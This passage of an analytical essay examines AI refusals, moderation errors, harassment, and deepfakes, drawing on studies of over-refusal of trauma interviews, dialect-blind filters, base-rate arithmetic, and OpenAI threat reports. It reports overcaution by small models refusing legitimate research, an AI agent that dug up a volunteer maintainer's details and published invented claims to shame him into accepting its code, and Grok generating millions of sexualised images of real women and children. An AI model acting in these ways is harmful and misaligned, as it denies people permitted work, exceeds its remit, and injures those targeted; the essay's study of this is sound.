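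The lack of refusals for requests about a democracy is encouraging, but it comes from only 288 answers. If we treat those answers as independent, the true refusal rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 10,000 refusals per million requests.

Counts of refusals can also mislead because some refusals have mundane causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about politicians elsewhere, but also that some apparent refusals came from models that lacked information about the politician. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), text length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Content policy was the stated reason more often for GPT-5. The same study recorded a refusal over Wikipedia's "Tech bro" page, which has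 a section on political influence and Donald Trump.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a way to tell political censorship from other refusals. Researchers remove the political content from a request and check whether the model then answers. If it does, the political content probably caused the refusal. The test would suit an assistant that refuses to criticise a mayor by name but will criticise a fictional head teacher in the same words.

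### Filters that misjudge the speaker

Other mistakes affect people because of how they talk or what has happened to them. Older research found that hate speech classifiers associated African American English and reclaimed slurs with toxicity because they reacted to particular words and gave too little weight to context. Platforms are replacing those classifiers with language models, which can in principle take context into account.

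In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether the newer systems do better. They gave four general models and four systems built for moderation 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had already judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or with pride or affection, as members of a group sometimes do.

The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They did worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero. Calling every post a reclaimed use would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers had added definitions to the systems' instructions. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

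The test put the systems at a disadvantage in some ways. WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts, and the general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are about two years old. The people judging the posts also had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a filter can't know from an isolated post. But a filter on an assistant often lacks that information too, because users rarely begin by stating their race or sexuality.

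Chance and Chang tried to fix one system, Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, by instructing it that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its scores for how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for real insults. The instruction mostly made the model more lenient, and only slightly better at telling the two apart.

People who describe violence they have suffered can run into the same trouble. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries. Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused 44% of requests on average. The stated reason was often that the men's experiences were too graphic or that the model wouldn't promote violence, even though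 the prompts identified the task as research. African American English often led to refusals, and the n-word almost always did. The models ignored up to 65% of some men's accounts.

These 2024 models were small enough to run on fairly cheap hardware, and the leading assistants may well do better. The three people who did the same work by hand had no such difficulty. Anyone relying on the models' list of themes would have missed much of what the men said, even though nobody involved wanted to silence them.

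A model can also change how someone speaks without refusing anything. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that turn the dialect into standard English, and calls the result dialect erasure. A woman who asks for help with a tribute to her grandmother may get back fluent text that no longer sounds like either of them, which a count of refusals would record as a success.

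### A million requests about named people

Even a fairly accurate filter will refuse many more innocent people than harassers if harassers are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests about named people, and 1 in 1,000 comes from someone who wants to drive the person out of public life. The filter should then refuse 1,000 requests and allow 999,000. If it catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags 2% of the second, it makes 900 correct refusals and 19,980 mistaken ones, so about 4% of its refusals go to people who meant to drive someone out.

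All the figures are invented, so it is worth seeing which of them matter. Each row below describes a million requests.

| Share aiming to drive someone out | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken per correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 22.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 20.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 2.2 |
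| 1 in 100 | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 2% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.01% | 300 | 100 | 0.3 |

Catching more harassers hardly changes the ratio, but it changes a great deal if the assistant makes fewer mistakes about everyone else or checks only the kinds of request where harassers are common. Perhaps 1 in 10 people who ask for dozens of hostile messages to one person want to drive that person out, whereas hardly anyone who asks for a single letter of complaint does. The last row shows a hypothetical assistant that refuses only when the user says outright that he wants to silence someone. It misses 700 of the 1,000 harassers but makes three correct refusals for every mistake.

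The ratio isn't enough to decide whether a filter is worth having, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. Most people the filter refuses by mistake lose a minute rewording the request, while the reporter could lose her career. With the figures in the first row, the filter is worthwhile if the good from one correct refusal outweighs the harm from 22 mistaken ones, which might well be true. But if half the harassers go to another assistant, each refusal that stops someone comes with 44 mistaken ones.

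The mistakes may also fall unevenly. Suppose a tenth of innocent requests come from people whose dialect the filter handles poorly, and it flags 11% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. The total is still 19,980 and the overall error rate is still 2%, but that group now receives 55% of the mistaken refusals. A filter meant to stop people from being driven out of public debate would then make it harder for some of them to join in.

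### Whose standards should companies follow?

The conservative Media Research Center wants AI companies to "mirror the First Amendment", although it concedes that the Amendment restrains only the government. That standard would be very permissive. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (TechFreedom, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has held that the Amendment protects flag burning and lies about military honours. An assistant that followed it closely might have to write the essay arguing that a religious group should not be believed. But the Amendment protects people's own freedom to speak, and has never given them a right to have someone else write for them.

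TechFreedom itself demands instead that the government respect the First Amendment when it regulates what AI systems produce. The two demands can conflict. If companies have a right to choose what their assistants say, a law forcing them to be permissive could violate that right.

Others look to international human rights standards. Suzanne Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she complains that Anthropic tells its model to be good but gives users no rights if it isn't. She thinks Claude should be able to explain why it refused a political question and whether a less restrictive answer was possible. She also wants independent oversight and ways to contest unexplained refusals. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*,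 want Anthropic to commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. They argue that technology companies now act like governments because they write rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them.

No outside board could hear 19,980 appeals for every million requests. It could more usefully look for patterns, such as a group of users who make up a tenth of the total and receive half the mistakes. Oversight would probably help less with silencing. The resident knows when an assistant has refused him and can complain, but the reporter usually can't tell that an assistant wrote the insults in her inbox, let alone which one. Nossel wants recourse for everyone a model affects, but the reporter would first need to know whom to complain to.

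McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, are more worried about governments. They expect politicians to try to rewrite the documents in which companies set out their models' values. Such a change affects everything a model later learns, takes no technical skill to draft, and gives politicians something to boast about to voters. An American executive order against "woke AI" already uses the government's purchasing power for this purpose. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects the parts of these documents that express a company's values, though the government could still require companies to publish the documents. A broad company rule against silencing would be an attractive target for officials, because changing its definition of silencing would let them decide whose critics the assistant helps.

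The public seems less troubled by restrictions. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators* describes a global survey by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, which found support for strict limits on AI content, whether imposed by companies or governments. People answering such a survey probably have deepfakes and bomb recipes in mind, and few will have had an assistant refuse to read an account of how they were shot.

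Lawsuits could push companies to make their assistants refuse more often. A newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, but as the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* points out, an AI developer can't do that with its model's outputs and would have to rely on imprecise tools. The reporter might sue over 200 insults an assistant wrote, but most of the 19,980 people it refused by mistake would have nothing to sue over, so a company worried about its legal bills has little reason to consider them.

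## Does harassment drive people out of public debate, and what does AI add?

The case for refusing the resident's 200 insults depends on abuse making people stop speaking. If reporters hardly ever stop because of it, preventing silencing is a weak reason to accept 22 mistaken refusals for one correct one. Some researchers have asked people whether abuse made them hold back, and others have recorded what people did after being attacked.

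### What people say about their own silence

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of women in public life in late 2025. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Of these, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work, including harassment, doxxing and threats. A second report under the same title (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that 41% said they censored themselves on social media because of this violence, and 19% said they did so at work.

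The women chose these answers from a list of possible reactions, so the figures don't show how much anyone held back. A woman who deleted one sarcastic post could have ticked the same box as a journalist who was withdrawing from investigative reporting. An Indian environmental journalist told the researchers that she and others had begun to withdraw from such work after thousands of forwarded messages called her a traitor and local activists confronted her relatives.

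The researchers recruited through professional networks and invited people to pass the survey on, and they warn that the results don't generalise to all women in public life. The figures may be too high if women with bad experiences were keener to answer. But journalists who left the profession after being abused have probably dropped off the mailing lists, which would bias the figures downward.

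In an earlier survey, carried out in 2020 and published by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, 30% of 714 women journalists said they censored themselves on social media, compared with 45% of 351 in 2025. The share who had experienced online violence rose only slightly, from 73% to 75%. Abuse may have become worse for the women who receive it, or they may have become less willing to put up with it. The share who linked offline attacks to online abuse rose from 20% to 42%, which fits the first explanation. But the two surveys sampled different women, so some of the change may come from who answered.

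A Norwegian survey has a better sample and a less dramatic result. *Silenced by hate?*, by Fladmoe and Nadim, uses answers from 5,054 people surveyed in June 2016. The polling company had recruited its panel at random from the national population register, so the panel could include people who had stopped speaking in public years before. About 7% had received what they considered hate speech on social media, defined in the study as degrading, threatening, harassing or stigmatising statements. The researchers asked these people, "have you become more reluctant to express opinions publicly?"

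| What the messages attacked | More reluctant | Not more reluctant | Don't know | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits protected by Norwegian law, such as religion or skin colour | 27% | 66% | 7% | 73 |
| Those traits, or gender, personality or appearance | 26% | 67% | 7% | 179 |
| Only other things, such as their arguments or politics | 30% | 59% | 11% | 127 |

Roughly a quarter of the targets said they had become more reluctant, and most said they had not. Fladmoe and Nadim expected attacks on protected traits to silence more people than attacks on arguments, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. With only 73 people in the first row, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

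The overall figures don't show the difference between women and men. After attacks on protected traits, the odds that a woman had become more reluctant were about five times a man's, though the group was too small for the exact number to be reliable. Nadim and Fladmoe studied the question again in *Silencing Women?* (2019), using two large population surveys. More men than women had experienced harassment, mainly because men received more hostile comments about their opinions. Among those harassed, women were more likely than men to become cautious, and the gap widened as the harassment became more aggressive or more focused on group characteristics.

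People may also hold back before anyone has attacked them. Enock, Stevens and Sippy surveyed about 2,000 adults in Britain for *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (2024). They found that 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political views online, compared with 40% of men, and that women were more afraid of online harms. Fear of abuse could explain part of this gap, but so could anything else that makes women less inclined to argue about politics with strangers.

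Self-reports are indispensable because only the person who decided against writing something knows that she did, but her account of why is less reliable. A columnist who writes less since her second child was born may blame abuse because she remembers it more vividly than the lack of sleep, while another may have started avoiding a subject without noticing. Reports of what people intend to do are weaker evidence than reports of what they did or why. Nearly half the scholars in a survey across Europe and the US had experienced online harassment, according to Kjønnsforskning.no's *Online violence silencing academics* (2025), and many had considered becoming less visible or changing their research topics, though most of those may not have done either.

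Some people who seem to fall silent have only moved elsewhere. The sociologist Hedda Espeli found that online smears led some Norwegian women to choose forums they regarded as safe and unbiased, according to the Fritt Ord Foundation's *Without the social media, I would not have had the voice*. These women still express opinions, but readers of newspaper comment sections no longer see them. Similarly, if the reporter started a private newsletter about the council for 40 friends, the town would have lost its council reporter even though she was still speaking.

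### What people did after an attack

The most thorough study of behaviour concerns Wikipedia, where every change a volunteer editor makes is publicly recorded. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) examined 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, across six languages and 20 years. They compared the number of days an editor was active in the 100 days before and after receiving a toxic comment. They then made the same comparison for editors who had been equally active on average but had received an ordinary comment.

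If the first group fell from 20 active days to 17 and the second fell from 20 to 18, the estimated loss would be one day. The actual estimates ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian Wikipedia to 1.9 on the French. The estimate for the English Wikipedia, where the researchers had data on more than 36,000 recipients, was 1.2 days.

A day or so in 100 is an average over editors who reacted very differently. Some carried on as before and others never came back. Newcomers seem especially likely to leave. Editors who received a toxic comment after one of their first two contributions were 1.8 times less likely to continue. When the researchers simulated an attack in which every newcomer received such comments, the number of active editors fell substantially, but the simulation assumed that the comments cause people to leave.

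Toxic comments may not be the only reason Wikipedia editors contribute less. A long argument about an article may both lead to a toxic comment and make the editor who receives it lose interest in Wikipedia. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that editors themselves blame harassment. In an opt-in survey of 3,845 editors in 2015, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether.

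On Twitter, abuse was associated with more speech. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2022) draws on 79,799 conversations from August and September 2021, each started by a different person. In 10,953 of them, the person who started the conversation received a toxic reply. Of these people, 60.3% joined in their own conversations, compared with 47.4% of the others. They were also more likely to post something toxic themselves. About 31% of them showed no reaction.

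This is good evidence that people often answer abuse, but it doesn't show that abuse encourages them to keep speaking. Controversial tweets probably attract both insults and lively discussion. The researchers also waited at least two days to collect the replies and had to discard any tweet its author had deleted by then, so they missed the people who withdrew fastest. Someone can also reply to abuse and then avoid the subject for a long time.

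The details suggest that how the abuse reaches people matters. They joined in less when toxic replies were directly under their own tweet, and more when they were deeper in the conversation. Verified accounts, which at the time mostly belonged to well-known people and organisations, also joined in less. A reporter who gets insults in her inbox probably has more in common with those two groups than with the average Twitter user in an argument.

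In *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) reported that journalists typically waited about a day longer before posting again when attackers wrote more than 80% of the replies to a post. When attackers wrote fewer than 20%, the typical gap was about 46 hours, almost the same as with no attackers. This would make sense if journalists can ignore a few hostile replies but not a large number. But the result deserves little weight, because the researchers mention that political events and editorial schedules could also affect the gaps, and in one place they instead describe the gaps after heavy attacks as slightly shorter.

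Abuse of politicians is easier to measure than its effect. *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (2018) examines abusive replies to politicians' tweets before two general elections, and warns that politicians increasingly talk about their reluctance to face such treatment. Its data can't show how many left politics for that reason. People who decided not to stand also don't appear among the candidates, though abuse may have silenced them most completely.

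None of these researchers assigned abuse at random, which would be the best way to separate its effects from those of the quarrels that produce it. Sending reporters abuse for a study would be wrong, but a newspaper could randomly choose half of its willing reporters, have someone else remove the abuse from their inboxes for six months, and compare what the two groups wrote.

Until someone does this, it seems likely that abuse makes a minority of its targets speak less, and that women and newcomers are more likely to be in that minority. In the earlier example, the filter made 900 correct refusals and 19,980 mistaken ones, or about 22 mistaken refusals for each correct one. If 27% of the 900 targets would otherwise have become more reluctant to speak, the filter prevents this for 243 people, with about 82 mistaken refusals for each of them. A campaign of 200 messages is probably worse than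 what most of the Norwegians received, so the true ratio may be below 82. The filter would also spare many of the other 657 targets some distress, which counts as direct harm.

### Cheap words and expensive attention

Harassment used to take a lot of the harasser's time. If the resident needs two minutes to think of each insult, he spends nearly seven hours writing 200 of them, and the reporter clears them in one hour. Few people are angry enough to keep this up for a month. With an AI assistant, he spends a minute on the request, and she still needs an hour to clear the insults.

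The reporter could also use a language model to sort her mail and hide the insults, including differently worded ones that an older filter would have missed. But reporters rely on angry strangers for tips, and the model will sometimes hide those messages too. To find the tips, she would have to read the hidden insults.

Targets usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message. Posetti and colleagues, researchers for UN Women, asked women whether abuse they had experienced had involved AI, "to the best of your knowledge", and 24% said it had, including 19% of journalists and 30% of writers and other public communicators. These figures include faked images as well as text, and the researchers could not verify them. Some women may have blamed AI for abuse that a person wrote, while others may have received AI-generated messages without suspecting it.

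AI helps more with writing posts than with getting people to read them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian influence operation in which a user generated seven tweets with one request, and six of them appeared on different accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI thinks the difference had more to do with the accounts' followers than with the use of AI.

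This is a serious obstacle to persuading a country, but the resident only wants to wear down one woman, and he has her email address. AI may therefore add more to harassment than to propaganda.

### An agent attacks a volunteer

Some AI systems, known as agents, now act without a person writing or approving each message. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. His work includes deciding which proposed code changes the project accepts.

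Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that agents had been sending the project a surge of poor code, so its maintainers had begun to require that a human who understood the code take part in each new contribution. Shambaugh rejected a change proposed by an agent using the name MJ Rathbun under that rule. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, adds that the project had labelled the task as suitable for newcomers.

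The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a blog post attributing his decision to insecurity, ego and prejudice against AI. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as facts, and he thinks it was meant to shame him into accepting the code.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, but denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had been posing as agents elsewhere.

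The attack didn't silence Shambaugh. He wrote about it at length, and Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* still described him as a matplotlib maintainer months later. The agent published an apology. In his first account, Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, though he thought it would work "against the right person". He later wrote that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". The case supports the first two claims better than the third, because the one known target carried on.

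He may still be right about other people. A maintainer who was less confident or had something to hide might have accepted the code, or stopped reviewing code from strangers. Most volunteers could reasonably decide that an unpaid job isn't worth a public accusation of bigotry.

The case also shows a weakness in judging requests by their purpose. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for an attack or said that Shambaugh should stop doing anything. An assistant that refused only when a user announced a plan to silence someone would have had no reason to refuse. It would have needed to notice that it was about to publish damaging claims about a named person that nobody had checked.

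The post complained of "gatekeeping" and called the rejection discrimination. That complaint would be fair against a project that turned people away because of their race, but this volunteer had applied a rule that protects people's time. A crude policy against silencing might have counted the rejection as the offence.

### A campaign against critics

In the other case, OpenAI banned the account of someone it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Takaichi, a Japanese politician, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister.

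About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what seemed to be the same campaign, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user regularly asked for help with reports about what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI inferred from these reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters the effort was "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

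The refusal to help with the plan doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign. The material OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its models, and the user mentioned other AI models that organisations can download and run themselves. In this case, a company's policy could control only a small part of what the operation needed.

The requests for editing are harder to classify. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the model polished the reports. If a progress report helps a police unit keep a campaign of intimidation going, editing it supports the campaign's administrative work. But the edits themselves don't insult anyone or reach any dissident, and a clerk might ask for the same help with a routine report.

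It is unclear whether the campaigns silenced anyone. The user's reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up because of the harassment. But people who write progress reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove everything the user claimed. Three of the accounts the user had named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025. The campaign against Takaichi drew almost no attention. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most popular image on one art site had 108.

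OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts from China that did use ChatGPT to write social media posts and to help automate and expand their work. One refusal in October 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how often such users get what they want.

### When nobody can find the speaker

Much of the activity in OpenAI's February report was meant to drown people out. The user described flooding critical conversations with praise for the Party or with irrelevant material. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

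OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that people who measure China's influence operations by likes and retweets are "missing the point". OpenAI has an interest in its own investigations seeming important, but it is partly right about attempts to drown out critics, because a post can push another down the page without anyone liking it. A better measure is whether people looking for a critic can find him.

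By that measure, Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, had a real problem. The user claimed that the operation had created dozens of accounts resembling his. When OpenAI searched for his name on X in November 2025, the top results included many accounts with his name and photograph but not his real account. X had also restricted that account, and the user claimed that thousands of complaints from the operation had caused this. OpenAI couldn't confirm the cause. If the claim is true, the operation used both drowning out and removal against him.

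This method can hide someone who depends on search to reach an audience far more easily than it can hide Takaichi. A prime minister can call a press conference, and a few obscure posts won't prevent people from finding her opinions.

Mass-produced material can also crowd people out without any hostility. As far as anyone knows, the agents that sent poor code to matplotlib were mostly trying to help. But volunteers have to read each proposal, and reading machine-written code leaves them less time for a student's first contribution. A student who waits three months for an answer may give up, even though nobody wanted her to leave. The rule requiring a human contributor protects people like her by limiting the number of submissions.

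### How each view classifies harassment

Defenders of the liberal view and of the silencing view would both restrict threats, whether or not anybody falls silent. They disagree about messages that are lawful and mild individually but together drive a person out, such as the 200 polite questions about the reporter's last article. On the silencing view, the fact that she eventually gives up matters much more than the fact that no single question was objectionable. Many liberals will reply that the sender had a right to ask each question.

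Some liberals can still object to the total number of messages, because sending a person 200 messages is partly an act against her, like ringing her doorbell 200 times. This reasoning applies much better to her inbox than to a public page. If the resident posts 200 mild complaints about her on his own blog, she doesn't have to read them, and a liberal will usually defend him. Someone who holds the silencing view will see little difference between the inbox and the blog if she stops reporting in both cases.

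Generated messages make the liberal position a little easier to hold, because a limit on one man's 200 messages restricts one speaker, who can still send his opinion once. In the matplotlib case, if the operator told the truth, there may have been no human speaker, since nobody decided to say those things about Shambaugh. Readers could still have an interest in criticism of how a popular project treats contributors, but invented facts don't serve that interest.

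The two views disagree more deeply about criticism. The Norwegians attacked only for things like their arguments or politics were about as likely to become reluctant to speak as those attacked for their religion or skin colour. If a company counted only the effect on speakers, it would have to worry about hostile criticism as much as bigotry. Liberals can use this as a warning, since an assistant that refused to help people attack each other's politics would be nearly useless in a democracy.

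But the Norwegians were describing messages that they considered degrading, threatening, harassing or stigmatising, and few people would describe a harsh but accurate critique that way. In the Wikipedia study, editors who received ordinary comments showed no significant drop in activity, even though some of those comments presumably pointed out mistakes. This suggests that hostility drives people away more than disagreement does. A supporter of the silencing view can therefore object to the insults without objecting to the critique, although a particular reporter might still take an accurate critique badly enough to withdraw.

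The two sides also disagree about what to do when the same message affects people differently. Suppose a man and a woman on the council receive identical abuse, and she is more likely to stop speaking. On the silencing view, the message to her is worse because the town is more likely to lose her contribution. Most liberals want the rule to depend on what the sender does. They argue that he can't know how resilient each councillor is, and that a councillor shouldn't have to put up with more abuse because she refuses to be driven out.

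## Do deepfakes of real people silence them?

Harassers usually need many messages to wear someone down, but a single deepfake may be enough, and its maker needn't contact the target. Some deepfakes, like the one of the councillor, are sexual images made without the person's consent. Others show a real person saying things they never said, and are meant to pass as genuine recordings. The video of the prime minister is satire and is labelled as such. All three kinds can affect what the person shown is able to say, but in different ways, and "silencing" is sometimes the wrong word.

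### Forced to answer

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe several harms that a deepfake can do to the person it shows, including one they call virtual domination. Members of the Reddit forum where deepfakes first spread requested a particular actress in a particular sex act as casually as people order pizza toppings. Rini and Cohen think this turns a real woman into a toy, even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

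Another harm that Rini and Cohen describe concerns speech. They retell a legend about Lyndon Johnson, which they say is almost certainly untrue. Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he only wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick played on a politician with a deepfake. Most people realise the video is probably fake, but comedians joke about it, reporters start hinting at it in interviews, and the politician finally has to call a press conference.

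In their view this harms him even if everyone accepts his denial, because somebody has illegitimately compelled him to say something he didn't want to say. They call this illocutionary harm, a term Schiller uses in a different sense, and think it is separate from distress and loss of reputation. When police pressure an innocent woman into confessing, they abuse her specifically as a speaker, whatever happens at her trial. A deepfake that forces someone to deny it is a milder abuse of the same kind.

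A forced denial is nearly the opposite of silence. The politician speaks on live television and his audience understands him, but he has lost the power to say nothing. Liberals value that power too. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag, and someone can object to forced denials in the same spirit without accepting the silencing view. The denials may also silence him somewhat as a side effect, because interviews about the pig can leave less time for housing and the rest of what he has to say.

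The word "illegitimately" matters a lot here, since true stories also force people to respond. If the reporter discovers that a councillor charged the town for his holiday, the councillor will have to answer against his will. The pig video is different because somebody invented the event. The legendary rumour also invented an event, without any technology, and Rini and Cohen accept that deepfakes add nothing new in principle. They argue that the difference is practical, because bored teenagers and jilted lovers can now do what once took a skilled forger.

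A deepfake can force the person it depicts to respond even when its content is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi, who had not come out publicly, avoided the subject for several years, and respectable publications did not pursue it. Rini and Cohen ask what would have happened if someone had made a deepfake in which she announced that she was a proud lesbian. She would have had to confirm or deny it. The video would not have misled viewers about her sexuality, but she would have lost the choice of whether and when to speak about it.

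The most speculative harm they describe is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone circulates many slightly altered videos of events like last night's party or last week's dinner until the target no longer trusts her own memory. In one experiment they cite, people agreed to confess in writing to cheating at gambling after researchers showed them doctored footage of it. If anyone managed this on a large scale, it would silence the targets very thoroughly, because they could hardly testify about events when they doubt their own memories of them.

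### A stolen voice

Some fakes change what an audience thinks a person has said. In 2016 the governor of Jakarta, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, criticised opponents for using religion in politics. Someone removed a word from the recording, which made him seem to criticise the Koran itself. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. People held him responsible for a criticism he had never made, although nobody had stopped him from speaking.

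The philosopher Tom Roberts distinguishes deepfakes by whether they address their audience. In a closed deepfake, such as one of two politicians plotting together, the people shown talk only to each other, and the video works as a false record of events. In an open deepfake, the person shown speaks to the viewer, as when a company director tells an employee to make a payment or a daughter begs her father for help. Closed fakes mostly give people false beliefs, whereas open ones are meant to get them to act. In an open fake from March 2022, President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms, though the video was crude and probably fooled few of them.

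Roberts thinks open fakes can involve a special cruelty, because they exploit trust that other people have built up. A father who pays a ransom after hearing his daughter's cloned voice loses as much money as a man who pays a fake tax official, but the fraudster has also exploited the father's love for her.

In this example, the daughter's voice still persuades, but someone else is using it. An open fake starts to silence the person it imitates when people who were fooled once stop acting on that person's real messages. Suppose someone fakes a video of the flood warden ordering residents out of their homes, and they spend the night in the school gym but no flood comes. The next time the real warden posts a video, some of them will take it for another hoax, so the warden will have failed to warn them. This is illocutionary disablement, as with the joke accounts.

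The damage is fairly easy to repair, though. The warden can tell residents to check the council's website, and a company can tell its staff to ring back before paying anyone. But a woman has no similar check to offer a man who thinks she is only pretending to refuse.

Most fabricated statements are therefore better described as theft of a person's voice than as silencing. The theft is wrong from the start, even if the person never loses an audience.

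### Doubting real recordings

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Rini has argued elsewhere that people have a reason to be truthful when they know somebody might be recording them, and that deepfakes weaken this reason.

In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Politicians who did this gained some support when participants had read about the scandal, but the excuse mostly failed when participants had watched a video of it. This is reassuring, though the experiments took place before good video generators were common, and people may now be more willing to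 doubt what they see.

People who need a recording to be believed have the most to lose from deepfakes. A foreign-trained nurse whose managers think nurses like her exaggerate might have convinced them with a phone video of a mislabelled drip. If they can reply that anyone could have faked it, she has only her word again. A senior doctor might have been believed without the video. Deepfakes can discredit the nurse in this way even if nobody has ever made one of her.

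### What Grok produced

The largest known episode of sexual deepfakes began in late December 2025. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social media platform X, where users could ask it to alter photographs. Many asked it to undress women and children or pose them sexually, and it posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

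The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images to estimate how many were sexual. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies a higher total of about three million. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated from them that Grok had made about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

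The total of three million presumably includes some images made with consent. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that it did not assess consent. Some users, like Musk, had presumably asked for pictures of themselves. But other counts suggest that the scale is about right. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or about 160,000 that day. The *Times* estimate works out at 200,000 a day. AI Forensics' *Flash Report* found that more than half of the images with people in them showed someone in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Even if only a tenth of the images of women in the *Times* estimate were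 made without consent, Grok would have made 180,000 such images in nine days.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week, it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users of Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private. In February, Reuters found Grok producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

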